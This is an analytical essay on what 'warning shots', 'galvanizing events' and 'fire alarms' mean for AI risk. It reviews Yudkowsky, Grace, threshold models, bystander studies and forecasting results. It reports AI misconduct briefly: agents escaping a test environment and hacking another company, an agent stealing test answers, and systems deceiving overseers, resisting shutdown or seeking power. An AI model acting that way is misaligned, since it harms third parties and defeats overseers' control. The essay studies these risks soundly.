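# Warning shots, galvanizing events and fire alarms for AI risk

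## What do people mean by a warning shot, a galvanizing event and a fire alarm?

Warning shots, galvanizing events and fire alarms are events that might make people more cautious about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while that can still help. People who expect AI to become dangerous argue about such events because many of them doubt that companies and governments will act on arguments alone. *Warning shots* (2026), an essay that disputes the idea, describes a common belief that governments will do nothing about the largest AI risks until an AI goes rogue and people die, as they did at Chernobyl or on 9/11. People use these terms inconsistently, and it is hard to discuss whether such events produce caution until it is clear which events count.

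Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". A galvanizing event can be much less closely related to the danger that people end up worrying about. Mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed, began to appear in people in Britain in 1995, and over the next few years opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of historical cases from the research group AI Impacts, connects the two but rates the disease's relevance to genetic modification as low. When an ordinary fire alarm rings in an office, people who had been ignoring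 a smell of smoke get up and leave, because they no longer risk looking foolish.

A warning shot usually means an event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger from AI. A galvanizing event moves people from inaction to action, regardless of what it proves about the danger or which direction they take. A fire alarm is a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is now socially acceptable. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If ten engineers each read a worrying report alone, they all know what is in it, but none can be sure that the other nine have read it. If someone reads it aloud to all ten in one room, each knows that the others have heard it too.

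### The danger and the audiences

The larger danger usually involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or more capable systems. Many current systems work as agents, taking many steps towards a goal with little human direction and using tools such as a browser or a command line. Misalignment means that an AI pursues something other than what its developers intended. A minor example is an agent that steals the answers to a test when its developers wanted it to solve the problems. The extreme form is loss of control. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes this as models departing from their authorized constraints so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. Writers call a risk "existential" if it threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

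An event can alarm some of the relevant audiences, which are AI developers, governments and the public, without alarming the others. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), a post on AI governance, says that who needs to be alarmed depends on the measure sought. A safety agreement between AI companies might require alarm only among those companies' leaders, whereas national regulation requires it among people in government and perhaps among the public too. The public may never learn of some events. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay that argues for an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI, points out that outsiders cannot know the full extent of what armed forces do with AI, so a military development might startle only the people with clearance to see it.

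### Harm, evidence and response

Definitions of a warning shot contradict each other on whether it causes harm. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that, by definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot. Gwern gives the example of soldiers at a checkpoint who fire to warn an approaching car. If the car keeps coming and they kill the people inside, the news reports a shooting, not a warning shot. The newsletter The Option Space defines a warning shot as an event serious enough to draw attention to future risks but short of a global catastrophe.

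The usual historical example, the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, fits the middle position better than the EA Forum's. AI Impacts rates the harm as too small to measure, but AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an explainer for newcomers, treats the accident as a notable warning shot because it marked a turning point in how Americans saw nuclear risk. Galvanizing events and fire alarms don't have to involve any harm. For example, AI Impacts links the rise in European opposition to genetic modification to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which hurt nobody.

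The terms are easier to distinguish by the role evidence plays in each. A warning shot has to reveal something about the danger, not just scare people. A galvanizing event can move millions of people even if it is poor evidence of the danger, as mad cow disease was for genetic modification. A fire alarm's strength as evidence hardly matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, remarks in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He could not recall any alarm in his life that had turned out to mean a fire. People leave the building anyway because, once the alarm rings, they know that leaving won't embarrass them.

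By definition, a galvanizing event prompts people to act, but not necessarily to reduce AI risk. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* imagines AI-written software that lets one drone beat ten others in a dogfight. Officers who watched that might well conclude that their country needs more AI, and sooner. AI Impacts lists a related term, the "Sputnik moment", for the shock of learning that a competitor has an ability one's own country lacks, and the natural response is to race. A fire alarm guarantees less than a galvanizing event, since it lets people act without shame but doesn't ensure that they will.

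The main dispute is whether a warning shot must change minds, which is why people speak of strong and weak ones. A strong warning shot changes the minds of most sceptics or decision-makers, while a weak one only has to be visible evidence of the danger. Alignment researchers who argued over this distinction tended to treat it as a scale based on the size of the incident. A cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would object, is near the bottom. An AI that runs a company and embezzles from it is higher, and an AI that tries to take over the world and fails is at the top. But a small incident with a vivid story may persuade more people than a large one that nobody understands.

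Gwern sees a problem with defining a warning shot by its effect. He writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a glimpse of disaster where another sees a minor bug that engineers have already patched. Someone who promises to worry about AI once there has been a warning shot may therefore be promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. And if an event counts as a warning shot only when it changes minds, then warning shots work by definition. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* avoids this problem because it separates the question of whether an event will happen from whether it will be "successful", meaning that it leads to effective action.

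### The competing definitions of a warning shot

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, proposed the most demanding of the well-known definitions in 2020. He first described an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. Then he put a number on it: the event must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who are sceptical or dismissive at the time. His illustration was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world, and gets only as far as North Korea before somebody stops it. (He thought such events unlikely.)

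Others in the discussion thought this definition was too strict. One objected that COVID-19 probably wouldn't count as a warning shot for pandemics, and that there might never be another warning shot for any existential risk. Someone else could think of only one candidate, an asteroid that humanity had to divert from the Earth, and was unsure whether even that would convert half the sceptics. Kokotajlo partly conceded the point. He agreed that smaller events which persuade, say, a tenth of the sceptics were worth considering, and that a series of minor incidents which gradually persuaded most of them would do as well as one big one.

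Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, proposed another standard in 2024. He defines a "convincing" warning shot as one after which more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development. This threshold resembles Kokotajlo's, but it applies to a narrower group and requires a more specific change of mind. A minister who becomes frightened of AI and doubles the budget for safety research would count toward Kokotajlo's threshold but not Segerie's.

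Most later usage is far looser. In August 2026 *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, applied the term to a series of incidents that, in its author's view, people had mostly ignored. The first was Anthropic's report in November 2025 that a Chinese state hacking group had used the company's Claude model to automate about 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. This was misuse, since the AI did roughly what its operators wanted, so it would not count under the definition in *Preparing for a warning shot*, which requires a public display of misalignment short of existential disaster. Some alignment researchers have instead drawn the line at deployment. They count a deployed model that deceives people and tries to avoid detection, but not deception that a laboratory finds in its own tests.

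By the summer of 2026 commentators had also begun to speak of a "clean" warning shot, an incident in which AI's central role is unambiguous. A pandemic might not qualify, even if AI helped cause it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that the origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, and that a pathogen designed with AI's help might carry no trace of that help. Millions of people could die in such a pandemic without anyone learning much about AI from it.

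People who agree on every fact about the attack on Hugging Face could still disagree about whether it was a warning shot, because they may define the term differently. The attack does not meet the EA Forum's definition, which requires a global catastrophe, but it was a warning shot in the loose sense, and far from the first. It also looks clean, because AI agents carried out the hacking themselves, and it was a public display of misalignment, because OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company. We cannot apply Kokotajlo's definition until somebody counts how many sceptics changed their minds. Segerie's requires most policy-makers to want AI development to stop, and the first official letters to OpenAI asked for much less. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the leaders of a cybersecurity subcommittee in the US House of Representatives called in OpenAI's chief executive for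 a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data. Gwern's definition is hard to apply, since a break-in at a real company is arguably a shot already.

### Where the terms came from

"Fire alarm" has the clearest origin of the three terms. Yudkowsky introduced it in an October 2017 essay to argue that AGI will not have one. He meant a social mechanism that gives people permission to act and lets everyone see that everyone else has received it. Later writers often dropped that part. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* defines the term as an event signalling that AGI may be imminent. Its example is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided that people widely agreed beforehand on what such a medal would mean. Without that agreement, the medal would only be more ambiguous evidence. The EA Forum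 entry instead emphasizes common knowledge that a technology poses an existential risk, whether or not the technology is close.

AISafety.info credits Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) with the first use of "warning shot" in AI safety writing. Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a world in which automated systems sometimes fail badly: an automated corporation takes the money and runs, or a law-enforcement system resists being shut down. People in that world broadly understand the problem, but they cannot tell how large the risk is, and reducing it is expensive. They may therefore fail to respond, he wrote, "until we have a clear warning shot". He did not define the phrase, which suggests that he was borrowing an ordinary idiom. Yudkowsky had used a similar phrase in 2017, when he called AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, one of a few possible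 "shots across the bow". He meant a sign of growing capability, not of misbehaviour.

"Galvanizing event" has no standard source in writing on AI. AI Impacts defined it in one line in 2023 as an event that "stimulates people's willingness to take action", and cited nobody for it, although the same page gives sources for most of the neighbouring terms. The phrase is probably just everyday English. Scholars of protest use a similar term, "trigger event", for a shocking and well-publicised incident that vividly reveals a social problem, and political scientists use "focusing event" for a sudden and harmful one that puts a problem on the policy agenda. In *AI risks are here*, written for privacy and AI governance professionals, Bracy asks which "shock event" governments will be unable to ignore. The EA Forum uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern about an existential risk, even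 a persuasive book, but notes that people use both "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as synonyms for it.

| | Warning shot | Galvanizing event | Fire alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must there be harm? | Disputed: answers run from none at all to a global catastrophe | No | No |
| Must it be good evidence of the danger? | Yes, though people may dispute what it shows | No | No |
| Must people respond? | A strong one must change most sceptics' or decision-makers' minds; a weak one need not | Yes, towards caution or away from it | They must all know that acting is acceptable; they need not act |
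| Origin in writing on AI | Usually credited to a 2019 essay | No canonical source | A 2017 essay |

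## Why might there be no fire alarm for AGI?

Yudkowsky's case starts with an experiment in Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). The psychologists asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then piped what looked like white smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Other students sat in groups of three where nobody knew what was going on. Somebody reported the smoke in only three of these eight groups, although by Yudkowsky's account it grew thick enough to make people cough. Of the students who each sat with two actors instructed to stay calm, 10 percent reported it.

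If each member of a group had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance of all three sitting still would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 percent, so about 98 percent of the groups would have reported the smoke. Only 38 percent did. We would expect that rate if each member had roughly a one in seven chance of acting, which is not far above the figure for students who sat with actors. Eight groups is a small sample, but if company made no difference, five of them would almost never stay silent by chance.

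The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people worry privately but stay calm in public, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In Yudkowsky's account, people hide their worry to avoid looking panicky while they check how others are reacting.

People walk out when a fire alarm rings, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. Yudkowsky argues that if they had stayed in their seats when they saw smoke because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate even more over an alarm. They hesitate less, so he concludes that they had been afraid of looking foolish. This inference is a bit shaky, because schools drill children to walk out when the alarm rings, and habit might make adults leave whether or not they feel embarrassed.

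### Thresholds and common knowledge

A simple model shows how a room full of worried people can stay in their seats. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) supposed that each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model also applied to strikes, voting and leaving a boring lecture. He suggested that "helping thresholds" could describe bystanders in an emergency.

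Suppose ten people are in a smoky room, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must leave before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 leaves first, followed by the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all ten have left. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still leave but the other nine would stay, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

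Granovetter's own example had 100 people and came out the same way. His general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has acted by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the crowd stops growing once r = F(r). In the stalled room, one person in ten has left and only one person in ten has a threshold of one or lower, so nothing more happens.

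Granovetter warned against guessing what individuals want from what the group does. He imagined two crowds that differed in only one member. Newspapers would describe the first as rioting radicals and the second as solid citizens who looked on while a troublemaker broke a window. By the same reasoning, a profession in which hardly anyone acts on AI risk may contain many people who would act if a few colleagues went first.

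A public alarm can get the other nine to leave in two ways. It can lower people's thresholds by making leaving less embarrassing. If everyone in the stalled room needs one fewer companion than before, the thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, and the whole room empties. An alarm can also change what people expect of each other. Someone who is sure that the other nine are about to leave can get up immediately, even with a threshold of 9. But Ann can be sure that Bob will leave only if she knows that he heard the alarm and that he is equally sure that she and everyone else will leave, which is why common knowledge matters.

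The sociologist's model, in which people wait and watch, leaves out what they know about one another. Michael Chwe added this in 1999. In his version, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, each person knows only the thresholds of people who have talked to them. Two colleagues who would each speak up if the other did too may therefore both keep quiet, because neither knows the other is willing.

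It would be a mistake to lean too hard on the room where one changed threshold stops everyone. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, pointed out that Granovetter's people follow their thresholds with perfect consistency. They reran the model with a little randomness, so that a person sometimes moves too early, holds back, or returns after leaving. The probability that a person acts becomes

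p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the share of the group already acting (both in percent), and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, one of the values they used, someone in the stalled room who wants to see 20 percent of the room leave and has seen 10 percent leave has about a 12 percent chance of going in any one round. Sooner or later somebody probably will, and others can follow.

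With this small change, most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model disappeared. Chance moves could even start a cascade in a group where nobody had been willing to go first, and the effects grew with the size of the group. A society arguing about AI is far larger than a room of ten, so it may not need an alarm to get the first few people to act, though it could still need one to get everyone to act in time.

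### Why Yudkowsky expects no such signal

Yudkowsky wrote for people who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety work. He argued that they were implicitly planning to wait for some unspecified event that would show everyone AGI was close. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if we detected an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky thought that anyone with a good reason to wait would have a schedule showing what to do and when to start, and that anyone without one was just procrastinating.

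Eliezer Yudkowsky's first reason to expect no clear signal is that inventors have misjudged even their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

Both stories hold up reasonably well, but they are recollections. Wright told his in a speech in 1908, to explain why he had stopped making predictions, and he was remembering a year of disappointing glider trials. The Fermi story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard. In Szilard's version, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when a colleague pressed him, put the chance at ten percent. The colleague, Isidor Rabi, objected that ten percent is not remote if it might kill you. Fermi was soon running experiments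 to find out whether uranium gave off the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. So he did not wait for the odds to improve, which supports Yudkowsky's advice rather better than it supports his point about forecasting. (Yudkowsky also has Fermi saying in about 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits that he lost the citation.)

A few anecdotes can't show how often experts make this mistake, and experts have also expected some technologies too soon, notably fusion power. But Yudkowsky argues only that not knowing how to build something feels much the same fifty years beforehand as two years beforehand, so a listener learns very little from a confident "fifty years". Such predictions can still be right, as when people said that flight was decades away and it was.

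If an AI researcher with average knowledge sees no route to AGI, that is some evidence that there isn't one, but it is weak evidence about what researchers at the leading laboratory can see. A technology arrives when the best-informed people work out how to build it, and most experts are not among them. In 1942 the first nuclear reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and physicists outside the project could easily have gone on thinking that nuclear energy was decades off.

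Researchers also tend to judge the distance by how hard their work is today, and their tools keep improving. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how far back one would have to go before a single graduate student could now do in a week anything that the whole research community could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. Yet engineers at the frontier will always find their work difficult, because companies don't pay them large salaries to do what a student can do in a week. He compares them to Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", at a time when physicists had to split atoms laboriously by bombarding them. (Yudkowsky says that Rutherford was talking about fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938.)

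Yudkowsky suspected that many confident forecasts had no reasoning behind them. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another suggested scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. The best programs then scored 50 to 60 percent. Within months a paper reported about 70 percent, which was close to the predicted limit but did not refute the forecast. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should be able to list easier things that will be impossible in two.

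An awkward pause at a conference is weak evidence, but Yudkowsky also cited something stronger, a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some researchers were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked the same thing about every occupation, and their forecast took 121 years to reach 50%. Readers of the essay suggested a possible reason for the gap. The second group had first estimated when four specific jobs would be automated, and then when a job they expected to take especially long would be, so they may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. That would make their answers more reasonable, but forecasts that shift by 77 years depending on how the question is asked are still a poor basis for planning.

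Yudkowsky also argues that any sign of approaching AGI will be open to dispute. AI's first impressive feats will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so each success partly shows that the task was easier than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned a little about progress in AI, but mostly that a machine can play superb chess without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's success at Go more seriously because its methods were more general, but he admitted that others could reasonably say Go had turned out to be easy too.

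Sceptical researchers had said they would believe AGI was imminent if they could see how to build it with their current tools, if their own work no longer felt hard, or if a machine's conversation struck them as intelligent. Yudkowsky thought that all of these signs would come too late to be useful, at about the same time as AGI itself. He expected there to be warning signs, but never a moment when everyone knew that everyone else had accepted them as warnings.

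He also argued that even a good signal would not suddenly make people competent, which he calls the law of continued failure. In his example, a country that protects its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored as plain text will not start behaving sensibly after thieves expose a hundred million of them, because a country capable of that response would never have had such passwords. He saw a similar pattern when raising money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation he co-founded. People who had given the previous year usually gave again, while those who had planned to give "next year" often postponed again.

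The essay ends with a test for readers who feel too uncertain to act. A reader who thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years imagines that everyone on Earth agrees on that figure and on the right thing to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date was not the real reason for the reader's hesitation.

### Grace's reply

In *Beyond Fire Alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) agreed with about half of the essay. She tentatively accepted that people respond more slowly to a danger when others are watching, but she didn't think they were waiting for an alarm, and she doubted that one would free them to act.

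For one thing, people often ignore real fire alarms. Grace describes a filmed British rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm sounded alongside the smoke. A woman on her own jumped up to investigate, while participants sitting among actors stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and left quickly when a person in a fire warden's vest told them to go. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. This is not strong evidence, since the researchers never wrote up the rerun and Grace was not sure that reluctance to leave explained the deaths in Manchester, but it is enough to show that people do not reliably leave when an alarm rings.

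This is a problem for the idea that alarms work through common knowledge. Someone who has seen people ignore an alarm can't be certain that they will approve of leaving this time. Common knowledge requires everyone to be certain of that approval, certain that everyone else is certain of it, and so on. Grace suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people who are asleep and by making a noise that nobody wants to sit through. In a school or dormitory, someone in authority will also be annoyed if you stay.

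An alarm can also help with embarrassment, because it gives a cautious person evidence to point to. If you get up because you think you smell smoke, your housemates may think you're just nervous, but they can't easily say that if an alarm is ringing. Such evidence can be stronger or weaker, and it doesn't have to reach everyone at once. There was already plenty of it for AI in 2021. Grace could cite a survey she had helped run, in which the median machine-learning expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at about 5 percent. Someone who quotes that figure at a meeting takes a smaller social risk than someone who says that AI seems frightening.

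She argues that most dangers get attention without any single moment that frees everyone to act. Concern about climate change grew over a long period, and she knew of no event that settled the matter. Scientists and governments took early precautions over the ozone layer and recombinant DNA after small groups raised concerns. Hiroshima came closest to a moment when the whole world could take a danger seriously together, but even then people could argue about the response, because it was far from obvious what "leaving the building" would have meant. Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

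Grace thinks that groups normally become worried in small steps. For example, one person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says it might be smoke, a third goes to look, and the concern either grows or fades. This process can fail. She and some colleagues once heard a very loud bang in a foreign city, and they joked about it and changed the subject while she quietly searched for news on her phone. But she also remembers a boyfriend coming to her door at three in the morning to ask whether she could smell smoke, which people wouldn't do if company simply paralysed them.

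In a large society, the process changes once a few people commit. They support each other and start to look down on those who stayed behind, and newcomers can choose which group to conform to. Being worried then marks a person as a member of one group, rather than just as fearful. That makes it easier for some people to join and harder for others, and Grace admits that it could prevent everyone from ever leaving together. Yudkowsky's picture of isolated, embarrassed individuals fits the start of this process better than its later stages.

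However, she drew her examples from memory, and they are mostly dangers that did attract concern. A fair test would also count the dangers that people ignored until it was too late. It is also doubtful that climate change counts as a success.

### What keeps people in their seats?

The smoke experiment does not show that people were afraid of looking afraid. Students who had failed to report the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. The students may have been hiding their fear even from themselves. But in an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people heard what sounded like somebody having a seizure in another room. Those who thought they were the only listener took less than a third as long to respond as those who thought others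 were listening too. Nobody could have seen how they reacted, so, as Grace points out, embarrassment explains that result poorly.

Grace also noticed that many things feel hard to do in front of other people for reasons unrelated to fear, such as wearing a cape in public, or walking out in the middle of a questionnaire because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling past the window. Perhaps people dislike standing out, or perhaps leaving a group feels like asking it to follow and risking a public refusal. A person could test the difference by saying, "I'm going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious." That should make leaving harder if they are ashamed of being afraid, and easier if they don't want to seem to be asking others to follow. Grace guesses that it would make leaving easier. It is also possible that the group is right and the lone student is too jumpy, since three people have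 more evidence between them than one.

Wider research on bystanders supports part of Yudkowsky's account. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) goes back to a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida of more than fifty studies. In the great majority of them, an individual was less likely to help when other people were present. Latané and Nida attributed this partly to fear of being judged, partly to people copying one another's inaction, and partly to each bystander feeling less responsible when somebody else could act. The last of these applies even when the bystanders cannot see each other.

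But a victim cares about whether anybody helps, and a larger group contains more people who might. Stalder found a small arithmetic error in the review, and correcting it reversed one of the conclusions. When bystanders knew about each other but could not see each other, a group produced at least one helper 89 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for someone alone, and larger groups were more likely to produce one. The 89 percent is an estimate, because those studies put one real participant among imaginary companions and the reviewers calculated what a group of such people would have done. When bystanders could see or talk to each other, group size made no clear difference, although a direct comparison still favoured the lone bystander.

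Later studies suggest that bystanders are even more helpful. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2019 Richard Philpot and colleagues analyzed street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine in ten of the conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present.

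How reassuring this is depends on which kind of emergency AI resembles. A street fight is obvious to everyone who sees it, whereas the evidence about AI has been ambiguous and slow to arrive, like the smoke. AI researchers also watch each other constantly, and larger groups did no better under that condition. One passer-by can sometimes break up a fight, but if one AI company stops training its models, its competitors can continue. A few bold people in a large group may be enough to sound a warning, but getting AI companies to hold back requires many people to act together, so each individual's reluctance still matters.

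### What is left of the essay?

These criticisms don't undermine Yudkowsky's advice not to wait for an undisputed sign, and Grace gives no reason to expect one. They disagree about what to do next. Grace objects to people who reason that, since no alarm will ever ring, they should act as though the building were on fire. The lack of an alarm is not evidence either way about whether there is a fire. If someone has looked at the evidence and thinks that AGI is distant or not very dangerous, Yudkowsky's argument gives them no reason to change that estimate. It is effective against people who already think the danger is serious but are putting off a response until others agree.

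Yudkowsky's defenders can use Grace's history to argue against her. If alarms are rare, people usually have to rely on slow argument and accumulating evidence. That is tolerable when a society can recover from its mistakes, but much less so if the first unmistakable evidence of dangerous AGI is the AGI itself. Grace concedes that the usual process does not look obviously good enough, and says in a footnote that she suspects coordinated action on AI will come too late. The rarity of alarms is then a reason to speed up the usual process, and she proposes several ways to do so, such as discussing a worry in pairs before raising it in front of a whole room.

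His prediction that people's state of knowledge would barely change until the end has fared less well. Near the end, he wrote, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, which is a real change in the evidence, though experts still disagree about how close AGI is. That disagreement fits his claim that every sign would be arguable, but a person could still have learned from the signs and become steadily more worried without there ever being a moment of general agreement. The law of continued failure has even less support, since he backs it with an imaginary country and some observations about donors.

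Yudkowsky's claim that there will never be a fire alarm for AGI is too strong, because he looked for one only among developments in AI. People install fire alarms, decide in advance what they mean, and practise responding to them. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks early and getting authorities to commit to particular precautions if a system reaches them. People can write such a rule long before any emergency without looking frightened, and those who later act on it can say they are only following the rule. A university could even order all of its researchers to drop their work and spend a day on AI risk whenever a bell rang. The bell might be no better at detecting danger than a dormitory alarm that goes off over burnt toast, but people would still respond. However, nobody has the authority to make every company and government developing AI respond to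 an alarm, as a dean can make everyone leave a dormitory.

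## How much does an alarming event change what people believe?

Without a dean to order everyone out, an alarming event has to work mostly by changing what people believe. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change for someone who reasons consistently. It starts with the odds a person gives to a danger being real and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event was if the danger is real than if it isn't:

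odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(event | danger) / P(event | no danger).

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that AI poses a severe danger, which is odds of 1 to 99. Then an AI does something alarming that was twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds rise to 2 to 99, or a probability of about 2%. If the event was fifty times as likely, the odds rise to 50 to 99, or about 34%.

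The formula has no term for how shocking the event was. A second sceptic, who has always expected AI agents to break into computers now and then, might have put the chance of a break-in within a few years at 90% if AI is basically safe and 95% if it is dangerous. When one happens, her probability that AI is dangerous rises from 1% to less than 1.1%. Somebody who is already very worried may have expected the break-in just as confidently, and will also change their mind very little. They can agree on every detail of the incident and still disagree about the danger about as much as before.

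Many disputes over whether an incident "proves" anything are probably about what each side would expect to see in a world where AI is safe, which the incident can't settle. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares the "doomer" and "boomer" positions on Lex Fridman's podcast and traces their dispute over existential risk largely to different beliefs about causes. People who disagree about causes will assign different likelihood ratios to the same event. They could at least write those ratios down before the next incident, when neither side knows which of them it will favour.

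Bayes' rule also limits how often a person can expect a big surprise. Their present forecast has to equal the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each one is. So a sceptic whose forecast is 1% can't give more than about a 3% chance to an event that would raise it to 34%. A sceptic who promises to wait for a very convincing warning shot is therefore waiting for something they should expect almost certainly won't come. And if an incident would make someone more worried, a long stretch without one should make them somewhat less worried.

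Several weak events can change beliefs as much as one strong event, as Kokotajlo conceded when others criticised his definition. Five events, each twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would raise the sceptic's estimate from 1% to about 24%, but only if each event is new evidence. Five break-ins by the same model through the same flaw are closer to one event than to five, and once everybody expects break-ins, another one adds very little evidence.

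A single number like 1% may also be a poor description of a sceptic's view. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. Its example is a die on which you know that one side has a star, three others might have one, and two don't. The chance of rolling a star is then somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. If someone uncovers one of the three doubtful sides and finds a star, the range narrows to between 2/6 and 4/6. An incident may similarly rule out the most reassuring possibilities about AI without making the worst ones any more plausible, a change that is hard to express with a single number.

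### What would move the sceptics?

Arguments alone have changed people's beliefs very little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent forecasting records) debated threats to humanity for four months. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views.

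The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried a smaller and more intensive exercise to find out what would change people's minds. It brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and talked in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise and the median concerned participant spent 31.

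Sceptics and concerned participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Two months later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

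The participants and researchers came up with about 250 events that might change people's minds, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. They asked each person how likely an event was, and what chance of existential catastrophe the person would give if it happened. Most answers took about ten minutes, but the researchers asked for about an hour's work on four questions.

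| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of the event | Sceptics' risk forecast if it happens | Concerned group's chance of the event | Concerned group's risk forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation (one-hour forecast) | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
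| AI causes two disasters, the second larger (ten-minute forecast) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| The same two disasters (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |

These figures are all group medians. In the question about two disasters, the first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to come within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. The 0.25% figure is for the single disaster, though some online discussions attach it to this pair.

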